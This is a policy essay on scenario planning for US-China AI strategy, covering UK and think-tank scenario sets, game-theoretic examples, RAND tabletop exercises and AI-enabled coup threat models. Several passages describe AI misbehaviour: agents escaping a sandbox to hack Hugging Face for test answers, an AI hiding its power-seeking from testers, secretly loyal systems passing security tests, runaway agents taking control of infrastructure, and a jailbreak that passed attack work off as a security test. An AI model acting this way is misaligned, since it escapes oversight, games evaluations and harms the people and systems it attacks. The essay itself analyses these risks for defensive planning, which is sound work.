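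The UK Government Office for Science lost some surprising combinations of assumptions when it merged two scenarios. Its 2023 set included a scenario with the highest scores for both capability and access, in which anyone could obtain very powerful AI and accidents and misuse followed. In the 2026 set, the only scenario with top capability scores 2 for access. The 2023 scenario also combined top capability with little use, whereas every 2026 scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. The office acknowledges that high capability and low adoption could occur together, but it doesn't describe such a future in any of its five 2026 scenarios.

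### Do the sets vary the actors?

The UK scenario sets mostly vary technology and economics. Global cooperation is the only factor directly about what governments want, and even at its highest score in 2026, strategic competition and the militarisation of AI continue. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the shared standards are mainly an agreement among allies, who suspect other countries of evading them. The Government Office for Science mentions universal support for safety standards only in its advice on testing policies against shocks, as an example of something "we don't expect to happen".

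The Centre for Future Generations goes further, since its factors include both an arms race and a binding agreement with China. But its scenarios don't always change what Beijing wants. In Plateau, talk of an arms race fades because officials on both sides stop believing that AI will give them a decisive military advantage. In Big AI, China falls behind because it lacks hardware. Neither scenario covers a China that could race but chooses not to. In the AI Futures Project's variation, China still races, and it steals American models twice.

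The published scenario sets do better at varying who or what causes harm. Criminals and escaped AI systems are both threats in Open Frontier, a hostile AI is the main danger in Take-Off, and hackers using open models do most of the damage in one ending of Plateau. In the variation on AI 2027, Agent-4 becomes an actor with its own plans and allies.

None of the UK factors specifies who the attacker is, however. The security scale combines AI systems escaping control with people misusing them, though one problem can worsen while the other improves. In Take-Off, the leading systems resist users' attempts to get around their safeguards but also work against their operators. In Transformation Economy, systems generally do what their operators intend, yet serious misuse continues. A planner who lowers the security score still has to decide which problem is getting worse.

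Researchers can include factors that describe the actors. Hua and Belfield vary the number of leading developers, whether they are companies or states, and whether they compete or cooperate. Kilian and colleagues vary who leads, in which region, and what kind of risk matters most. But Kilian and colleagues chose their four scenarios to match clusters of expert forecasts, so a future that few experts expected was unlikely to be included.

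### Keeping the set small without making it predictable

Planners have good reason to discard scenarios, because officials won't read hundreds of them. The Centre for Future Generations limited itself to about ten to avoid overwhelming its readers. But a limit on the number doesn't determine which scenarios to keep, and it is no reason to prefer familiar ones, since surprising ones take no longer to read.

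Contradiction is a better reason than surprise to rule out a pair of outcomes, because planners can't test a policy against a story that contradicts itself. The Government Office for Science required each scenario to explain how the world reached its end state by 2030. Planners can apply the same test to a surprising pair before ruling it out. If someone can write a believable chain of events that leads to both outcomes, the pair should stay.

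Planners can also deliberately choose scenarios that differ from each other. The UK's 2026 set does this well in one respect, because its five scenarios cover the whole scale from 1 to 5 on all six factors, whereas the 2023 set covered only 1 to 3 on global cooperation. But a set that covers the full range of every factor can still miss important combinations, such as very capable AI that anyone can download, as well as anything the factors leave out. The 2023 set partly made up for this with a separate list of "wildcards", unlikely events that officials could use to test their plans, though a busy team can easily skip such a list.

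For the stay-ahead plan, five of the 21 remaining combinations are enough to include every outcome at least once:

| Scenario | Beijing's first priority | Main threat | Do developers keep control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected race | Leading in AI | Rival state | Yes |
| Factories first | Using AI in industry | Criminal group | Yes |
| Inside job | Leading in AI | Insider | Yes |
| Runaway race | Leading in AI | Runaway AI agents | No |
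| Shared alarm | Avoiding loss of control | Runaway AI agents | No |

Four scenarios would have covered every outcome, but the last two are useful as a pair because they differ only in what Beijing wants. Comparing them shows whether a policy for dealing with runaway agents depends on China being frightened too. The "Factories first" scenario is harder to interpret because it changes both China's priority and the main threat. If the plan fails there, planners can test one of the unused combinations, in which China puts industry first and a rival state is still the main threat, to find out which change caused the failure.

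## Scenarios in which China behaves differently

In two of the five scenarios for the stay-ahead plan, Beijing wants something other than the most capable AI. In "Factories first" it puts AI to work in industry, and in "Shared alarm" it mainly wants to avoid losing control of AI systems. People call both of these a "benign China", but they also use the phrase for a China that makes and keeps agreements, which none of the five scenarios describes. These are three separate assumptions, and a government that treats them as one will probably change the wrong policies.

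### Three meanings of a benign China

If China is not racing, the United States has less reason to hurry. An American company could spend another six months testing a model and still be ahead. But if the Chinese government sees AI mainly as factory equipment, it may have no interest in negotiating a treaty about superintelligence, even if the United States has plenty of time to do so. The United States would still have to guard its models.

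If Chinese leaders are afraid of losing control of AI, joint safety research or a pause becomes worth proposing. But if they expected an American company to build something dangerous, fear might instead lead them to try to build their own version first, or to sabotage the American one.

If China is willing to cooperate, the two governments can remain rivals and still agree on hotlines, limits on military AI or rules that inspectors can check. In *AI risks*, Sullivan (2026) called for closer cooperation against military escalation, terrorist misuse and economic shocks despite the rivalry. But an agreement restrains only what it covers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers in 1972, and both went on adding warheads to the missiles. Beijing might also sign for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as lower tariffs.

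China's level of concern about AI, its pace of development and its willingness to negotiate could combine in any way. For example, it could be frightened, racing to develop AI and unwilling to talk, or it could be relaxed about AI and happy to sign agreements.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

In their January 2026 essay, Sullivan and Feldman build their eight worlds from three questions with two answers each. The first is whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. The second is whether rivals can copy a breakthrough easily, or only slowly and at great cost. The third is whether China is racing to the frontier or plans to imitate what others discover.

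The table changes only the third answer. Diffusion here means the spread and use of a country's AI systems, especially abroad.

| Technology | China | Crash programme | Export controls | Restraint | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | Racing | Perhaps a new Manhattan Project | As tight as officials can enforce | A joint agreement, but a fragile one | Matters less than protecting the lead |
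| Superintelligence, hard to copy | Not racing | Probably unnecessary | Not discussed | The US can slow down alone | Selective, for allies and partners |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Racing | High spending, but little value in a single national champion | Buy time at best, useless if China has its own chips | A joint agreement, somewhat more achievable | The main contest if chip controls fail |
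| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Not racing | A stronger case for holding back | Not discussed | Possible alone, but China might race in secret | Spread American systems before cheap Chinese ones |
| Bounded, hard to copy | Racing | Steady investment without an emergency | Still useful for slowing China | Aimed at misuse more than loss of control | Fast, at home and abroad |
| Bounded, hard to copy | Not racing | Unnecessary with a comfortable lead | Not discussed | Room to concentrate on safety | Safe systems matter more than speed |
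| Bounded, easy to copy | Racing | Keep up with China's pace or beat it | Little benefit, possibly harmful | Not discussed | The main contest |
| Bounded, easy to copy | Not racing | A weaker case for public spending | Not discussed | Not discussed | The main contest |

A new Manhattan Project makes sense in only one of the eight worlds, the one where superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing. In the worlds at the bottom of the table, changing China's strategy affects how much the government spends, but the two countries still compete mainly to spread their systems. So how much it matters whether China is racing depends on what the technology turns out to be like.

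The column on export controls has a gap because Sullivan and Feldman discuss the controls in all four worlds where China races but in none where it doesn't. A government that learned China was not racing would therefore get no advice on whether to keep them. It might drop them, since they would be slowing down a competitor that wasn't trying to win. But the controls help make American advances hard to copy, and Sullivan and Feldman think Beijing's decision to race depends partly on how hard it expects catching up to be. Dropping the controls could therefore lead China to start racing.

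China's strategy can also change after Washington has planned around it. American restraint looks safest if superintelligence is hard to copy and China is holding back. Sullivan and Feldman warn that in this scenario, an American success would set China racing "overnight". The United States would need to decide beforehand whether to share the technology, guard it or stop others from building it.

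They recommend that policymakers start from a base case and hedge against the worst scenarios. The matrix covers only China, so a policy based on a correct judgment of China can still be at risk from other actors. They note that if the United States slowed down in a world where copying is easy, someone other than China could overtake it.

### When only China is afraid

The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise in which people play governments, companies and AI systems and respond to events in turns. In one version, "Plan A", the American government is much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It leads an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible. In another version, "Optimal China", the Chinese government is worried and competent instead. It considers both human extinction and American dominance through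 AI unacceptable, and everyone else behaves roughly as the players expect them to in reality.

The humans won "Plan A" easily because they managed to pause. The AIs won just as easily in "Optimal China", where China could not get a pause. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support China's proposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

The difference comes from what each government could expect without a deal. The United States had far more computing power and was likely to win the race, so it would give up a lot by pausing. China was likely to lose, so it would accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future.

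Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose the winner of the race gets everything, and the United States wins with probability q if humans keep control. There is also a probability r that AI takes over and both countries get nothing. A pause removes that risk and gives the United States a share s of the benefits, with the rest going to China. The United States gains from the pause only if

s > q(1 − r)

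If q is 90% and s is 60%, the United States should agree only if it thinks the risk of a takeover is above one in three. China has at most a 10% chance of winning, and the pause offers it 40%, so it should agree whatever it thinks of the risk. In this example, the outcome therefore depends only on how likely the United States thinks a takeover is. The example makes the strong assumption that both countries would keep the deal.

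Washington may also have seen no reason for alarm. In "Optimal China", the American laboratories missed the AI's desire for power because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway.

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks China could have played the game more aggressively. Pressing for a deal early might have helped, but the game starts only about nine months before superintelligence, which leaves little time to close a gap in computing power or build a coalition. A China that became frightened three years earlier would have more options. A crisis could also change China's position. At one point in the game, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power, and Taiwan mattered more because it makes most of the new chips.

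These were single games, and the results come from one participant's notes. The person playing the AIs draws their goals from a range that includes friendly and hostile ones, so the AIs in the two games may have had different goals. The AIs also won partly through persuasion, and the participant doubted that real systems would be as persuasive. The bargaining problem is worth taking seriously because the argument for it holds up without the game, but the AIs' easy victories are much weaker evidence.

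This makes "Shared alarm" less reassuring for the stay-ahead plan than it first looks. If the Chinese government is frightened, there is an opportunity for a pause, but the US government has to want one too.

### Scenarios that leave Beijing's aims alone

Researchers can write a varied set of scenarios about China without changing what China wants. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report, describe eight futures. They combine two ways of developing AGI with four outcomes:

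| Outcome | Several developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The grid covers who comes out ahead, but neither factor covers Beijing's intentions, so a China that had never wanted to race could end up in several of its boxes. "The Corked Bottle" comes closest to a change of aims. As geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises it, the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale AI malfunction. A scenario like this can give Beijing a reason to be afraid, whereas "Optimal China" assumes that it is.

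Pavel and colleagues chose futures for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood, and tested them in 26 interviews. They warn that most interviewees were AI experts, whose blind spots may have carried over into the work. They also quote the economist Thomas Schelling on "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Many people in Washington are unfamiliar with the idea that China might choose not to race, which could be why so few scenario sets include it.

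RAND's exercise Two Moonshots gives China a fixed aim, which is to reach AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which players advised the US president. In the scenario, American intelligence first reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support.

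The players all heard the same report about China but disagreed about what to do. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. A race with China therefore doesn't determine the policy by itself, and the plan to stay ahead also depends on its assumption about control. Players also had to judge whether the technical claims were true, including that China could do it in 12 months.

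RAND could learn something about the remaining assumption by changing only the first message, so that American intelligence reports that the Party considered the programme and rejected it. The company's request would stay the same. If the players still recommended full speed, China was not their real reason for recommending it.

### The evidence on whether China is racing

Chinese policy emphasises using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, from August 2025, aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It sets no target date for AGI. This fits Brookings' finding that Chinese developers are running several other races. The plan is the best public evidence that AGI is not the government's first priority, although a government planning a secret crash programme could publish the same plan.

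Chip purchases are less clear evidence of the same thing. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent saw a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced American AI chip it can buy under licence. A country in a hurry should want as many as it can get. Bessent explained that China is trying to develop its own chips and is probably many years behind. That could mean that Beijing is willing to wait, or equally that it is preparing for a long race and doesn't want to depend on American suppliers.

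However, some Chinese companies openly want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said so in interviews in 2023 and 2024. Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar", and ChinaTalk estimates that China lags only slightly, which is surprising if its companies aren't trying to lead. But they got there partly by learning from American work, which a country planning to imitate would also do.

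Beijing also fights for access to better chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. This reaction shows that the chips are valuable to China, but companies need them to run existing models as well as to train new ones.

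Some Chinese laboratories appear to be racing while the state puts more effort into adoption. Sullivan and Feldman allow for such a mixture and suggest that it raises the chance of China following closely or even catching up unexpectedly. This evidence doesn't show that China has a state programme like the one in Two Moonshots, but it doesn't rule one out either. It would be most useful to know how Chinese laboratories divide their best chips between training and everyday use, but this is hard to see from outside.

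A China that isn't racing could still be dangerous. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Doing so doesn't require superintelligence. Bessent says that people are already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, even though those models are behind the American frontier.

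### What the AI dialogue has achieved

Willingness to cooperate is easier to observe, because the two governments are now talking. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Their officials held the first AI dialogue in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

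Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

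The military agreement is vague. VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. In a single sentence, Bessent described it first as human involvement in "any military decisions" and then as a ban on autonomy for "major military actions". An army that let AI choose small targets without human involvement would break the first version but might comply with the second.

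The incident channel has similar gaps. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an incident and who will answer at each end. The researcher Christopher LaRoche gives a good reason to settle this soon. If runaway AI agents from one country got into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking.

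A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gives 27 November as the date of the next round and names Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as the leaders of the first round. Because the preparations are still part of the trade negotiations, a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks, and Chinese officials may be attending partly for the sake of trade.

So far the dialogue is fair evidence that Beijing will cooperate on warnings and general principles. Xi's remarks about human control are weaker evidence that he fears losing it, because he gives up nothing by making them. The talks provide almost no evidence about racing. Bessent said the military agreement has "nothing to do with competition".

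Nobody has tested whether Beijing would accept binding limits on AI, since Trump opposes international rules of any kind. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more comfortable with talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely". The same problem arose in "Optimal China", where the side in the lead could safely hold talks but saw little reason to stop developing AI.

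### Being deceived and being provoked

Beijing has something to gain from appearing not to race. If the United States slowed down in response, a secret Chinese programme could take the lead. This is a serious objection to any policy that relies on Chinese goodwill, but a much weaker one to writing a scenario in which China does not race, because planners can test a policy against a scenario without believing it.

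How much the United States would lose if China deceived it depends on what the two have agreed to. Misuse of a hotline would do little harm, and talks can be useful even with a dishonest partner. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value such talks for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities, although Chinese officials presumably learn something too. Deception would do far more harm if the United States had agreed to a pause or to end export controls. It makes sense to start the less risky kinds of cooperation now and leave the riskier ones until each side can check on the other.

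Treating China as an enemy can create the hostility it assumes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models China and its rival as players in a series of games. The first is a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, even though both would grow fastest by cooperating. Decisive new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each make the competition worse. But cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems.

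A small example with invented payoffs shows how shared danger can do this. The American payoff comes first in each box:

| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Sabotage is the better choice for each country here, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 1. Now suppose that any sabotage, by either side, makes a disaster more likely and costs both countries an amount d. If d is 2, an American government that expects China to hold back gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by sabotaging. If it expects sabotage, it gets −1 by holding back and 0 by sabotaging. Each country should now do whatever it expects the other to do. If p is the probability that the other country holds back, holding back is the better choice when

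p > 1/d

With d at 2, each government needs to be more than 50% confident in the other. With d at 4, it needs to be only more than 25% confident. Greater fear can therefore make up for a lack of trust, as reliable inspections can when fear is weaker. But a government that puts d at 1 or lower should sabotage however much it trusts the other side, and a rival that understands this should do the same. Deception is most likely in this case. When both governments are afraid, the greater danger is that each wrongly expects the other to sabotage. The example treats the countries as equals, so it leaves out a clear leader's bargaining advantage.

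In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr worries about the moment when either country thinks the other is close to superintelligence. He proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In the example, reassurance raises p and threats lower it. American officials already give Beijing reasons to expect a race. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, which questions whether an arms race should guide American policy, quotes the US National Security Strategy's claim that AI "will decide the future of military power".

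Pressure doesn't always end cooperation, however. Beijing threatened to retaliate against the November chip rule, yet Xi met Trump the day it took effect and called for joint work on AI safety. This evidence covers only one week, and the slower effects may matter more. If American controls push China into making its own chips, the controls will eventually stop working, and Washington will have given up one of its few ways to slow China if it races.

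Some preparations make sense whichever mistake is more likely. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient and learning to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. But a president would still have to decide whether to approve a crash programme or accept a pause. To test those decisions, the stay-ahead plan needs two more scenarios. In one, Beijing signs a pause in 2027 and hides a large training run. In the other, Beijing has no plans to race but starts a crash programme after seeing the United States start one.

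## Scenarios in which the main threat is someone or something else

A government can judge the threat from China correctly and still be attacked by someone it never considered. Four of the five scenarios for the stay-ahead plan replace the rival state with criminals, an insider or runaway AI agents, but these are only the replacements that came to mind. Planners can search more widely by listing everyone with the means to do harm, or by assuming a disaster and working out how it could have happened. They can then check how much a policy depends on who caused the disaster by changing the culprit, or by hiding the culprit's identity from the players in an exercise.

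### Listing actors by access, capability and motive

Planners list more threats when they start with access than when they start with motive. People usually start with motive, as Clayton did when he named America's competitors. To start with access, planners write down everyone and everything that can reach a laboratory's models, its computers or the equipment those models control. They then ask what each could do with that access, and leave motive until last because it is the hardest to observe.

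Here is an illustrative list for the stay-ahead plan:

| Actor | Access | Capability | Possible motive | What the plan does about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Spies, hackers and its own models | High | Military or economic advantage | Restricts chips and guards against spies |
| Criminal group | Stolen passwords and open-weight models | Rising as models improve | Money | Little |
| Laboratory employee | Works inside | High, with the laboratory's own models | Money, anger or conviction | Little |
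| Company or government leader | Can order others to grant it | High | Power | Gives them better AI sooner |
| AI agents | Whatever their task requires, plus anything they can break into | High and rising | Finishing a task, or a goal nobody intended | Nothing |
| Careless researcher | Works inside | Enough to release something dangerous | None | Postpones rules that might help |

A planner can also pick an unusual combination from the columns and ask who might fit it. For example, an actor with inside access, high capability and no wish to hurt anyone can still be a threat. A careless researcher fits this description, and so, nearly, do the agents that attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test.

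The capability column goes out of date fastest. In its August 2026 technical report on that attack, OpenAI warned organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated hacking needs continuous human direction. It expects criminals and other attackers to start using groups of agents that share discoveries and build on each other's progress. If so, a small gang could soon do what planners once expected only from states.

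The list also helps planners match safeguards to actors. For example, a background check might catch an employee with large debts but not a hacker abroad. RAND researchers have applied similar thinking to biological weapons. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that they set out nine ways to reduce the risk from a range of actors who could use AI to design and release such weapons.

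### Working backwards from a disaster

*A Tradecraft Primer*, the CIA handbook, also describes "what if" analysis, in which analysts assume that an event has happened and explain how it came about. They choose a trigger, work backwards through what must have happened at each stage, and look for more than one route to the same event. They consider the consequences and list the signs that someone could have noticed along the way. This helps with events that people dismiss, because the group has to work out how the event could happen instead of arguing about whether it is possible.

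Suppose that in June 2029 a small group is ruling the United States without Congress or the courts. Most planners would call this absurd, because people who seize power normally need thousands of soldiers, police officers and civil servants to go along with them, and any of those people can refuse. So the analyst has to explain why nobody's refusal stopped the group.

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar offered three explanations, all of which involve AI doing the work of the people who might have refused:

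- A head of government or military commander replaces staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that one person.
- The leaders of an AI company, or insiders there, build systems with a secret loyalty. The systems pass their security tests, the armed forces adopt them, and they later carry out the coup.
- A few people get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy, persuasion or designing weapons. They use it to gain power gradually until they can take the rest.

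Working backwards also shows where someone could have stopped the plot. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies enforce rules against such uses, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

The stay-ahead plan would do little to prevent such a coup and might make one easier. Its security measures keep foreigners out but do not restrain the people who run the laboratories. If the plan grew into a secret crash programme, even fewer people would know what the best systems could do. But sharing those systems more widely would give foreign spies more places to steal them from. Planners would miss this trade-off if they considered only spies or only coups.

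A coup could also turn into a loss of control. Anyone who used AI to replace soldiers and officials would remove the people best placed to stop the AI if it disobeyed.

The argument depends on AI systems that could do most of the work of an army or a civil service, which no government has yet. A believable route to a coup is a reason to include a coup among the scenarios, but not evidence that one is likely.

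### Keeping the event and changing who caused it

Planners can also write several versions of one event that differ only in who caused it. A policy that works in every version doesn't depend on knowing the culprit, but if a policy works in only one, the government needs to be able to identify the culprit before using it.

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that the agents had come from a Chinese company, and wrote that the result would have been "an international crisis". He also asked how the attack differed from the Morris Worm, which a graduate student released in 1988 and which spread across the early internet. The worm was also an experiment that escaped, and a court convicted its author under the same computer crime law that Schneier thought might apply to OpenAI. Similar damage could therefore lead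 to a confrontation with Beijing, a criminal trial, or a company blog post about lessons learned, depending on who caused it.

An earlier case shows how easily investigators could blame the wrong party for an attack. According to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. The hackers got the model to help by presenting the work as a legitimate security test. Anthropic said "with high confidence" that the Chinese government was behind the attack, but no independent agency had confirmed this, and a Chinese embassy spokesman called the claim "unfounded speculation".

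Eight months later, OpenAI's agents really were taking part in a security test. In both cases the victims faced software that did most of the hacking with little human direction. An investigator drawing on the Anthropic case might well have wrongly suspected China in July 2026.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Planners comparing versions of an event on paper always know who was responsible, but an exercise can keep this from its players. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise kept the culprit secret for the first half, so players had to recommend a response before they knew whom they were responding to. RAND's October 2025 report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues), describes four runs of the exercise over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

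Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players took the roles of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless it stated otherwise, the players had to assume that politics, technology and the country's weaknesses were the same as in real life, so they couldn't rely on defences that didn't exist.

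Between 11 and 14 people took part in each run. Of the 50 places, current or former government officials filled 17, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest. Officials filled every place in the fourth run but only one of the 12 in the third.

In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on software-controlled machines, including driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Similar attacks had hit other parts of the world. The president needed advice even though the government was struggling to work out who was responsible.

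What the players recommended depended mainly on whom they suspected:

| Suspect | Response the players favoured | China's role in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful member |
| Runaway AI agents | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread | Essential partner |

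The players thought these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan and, in the same week, ask China to work closely with it to shut down infected networks. Waiting for proof was also dangerous, because runaway agents would keep spreading.

Some invented numbers show why it isn't enough to know who the most likely culprit is. Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that China did it, a 30% chance that terrorists did, and a 30% chance that runaway agents did. China is the leading suspect, but there is a 60% chance that the United States needs China's help. Let p be the probability that China is responsible, a the cost of striking China when it is innocent, and b the cost of failing to strike when it is guilty. On average, striking is the better choice only if

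p > a/(a + b)

If a mistaken strike would do four times as much harm as a missed one, officials should be more than 80% sure of their target before they strike. The players might strike when they were less sure than that. They said they would lean towards more aggressive responses if they couldn't rule out further attacks, so they would be under the most pressure to strike when they were least sure of the target.

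The players also looked for no-regret actions, which would help no matter who was responsible. They chose to strengthen cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres that the attacker might have entered, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. However, isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who relies on it, and players in every run questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown.

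The second turn took place a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through digital systems around the world, and were taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and nobody knew what they were trying to achieve. A president who had acted against China the week before would now have needed its help.

In every run, the players wanted to attack the agents but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing for discussing runaway agents, set up well before any crisis. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on could become one. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks needed to organise a response. Two groups discussed what the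 public should do. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The exercise is good evidence of what American officials and analysts would argue about, but much weaker evidence of what would work, because it doesn't test whether a response succeeds. The culprit was also the same in all four runs, so no group had to deal with learning that China really was responsible, or with evidence that was still unclear after a week. RAND is considering future runs in which players can quickly analyse and attribute the attack. Comparing those with the first four would help show how much difference attribution makes.

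The surprise was probably also smaller than it looks, because the players knew the exercise was about AGI and already suspected runaway agents in the first turn. A group that expected an ordinary meeting about Taiwan might have taken much longer to think of them.

### An accident that others want to copy

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of RAND's Viral Uplift exercise, with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. The scenario begins when someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, causing a global pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to get similar weapons.

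Threats of retaliation can't deter an accidental pandemic, since nobody decides to cause one. But afterward everyone else knows that such a virus is possible, and some of them have a motive to release one deliberately. A list of actors written before the pandemic would have underrated the threat from them. So planners need to ask who might imitate an event as well as who might cause it.

The players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular groups that might misuse them. Restricting models affects both careless and malicious users, but it also hinders legitimate scientists. Watching particular groups interferes less with science, but it only works against groups that have already been identified as possible threats. The players also debated whether AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them completely, and what kind of act should trigger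 retaliation.

Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A system that detects a new disease early is useful whether the disease came from a terrorist, an army or a broken filter. A planner could test this by changing who or what caused the outbreak. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran an exercise at the Munich Security Conference about the misuse of AI tools for biology. Early warning would also be valuable in that scenario, but tracking down malicious users would help far more than it would after an accident.

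### How long it took to identify the Hugging Face attackers

The attack on Hugging Face gave planners a real case to compare with the Robot Insurgency exercise. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 to look for the test answers.

Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that AI agents ran the attack from start to finish. The company suspected that they used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model that had none. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) says that Hugging Face suspected an agent acting on its own. But the company also wrote about an attacker "bound by no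 usage policy", which sounds more like a person or group using agents as a tool.

Early news coverage discussed more familiar actors. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that Hugging Face had not attributed the attack, and warned that state hackers and cybercriminals were starting to develop their own tools. Fortune (2026) mentioned that AI models are valuable targets for ransomware.

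OpenAI didn't suspect its own agents at first. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security team to investigate strange behaviour in its own systems. On 20 July the team found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised some of them as stolen in the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models were responsible. The announcement came ten days after the break-in began and five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* for the latter interval.

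RAND's players waited a week for the same answer, so the exercise got the timing roughly right. But in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, compared them with Hugging Face's evidence, and admitted responsibility. A foreign intelligence service would have no reason to do that, so the case is weak evidence that investigators could identify another kind of culprit as quickly.

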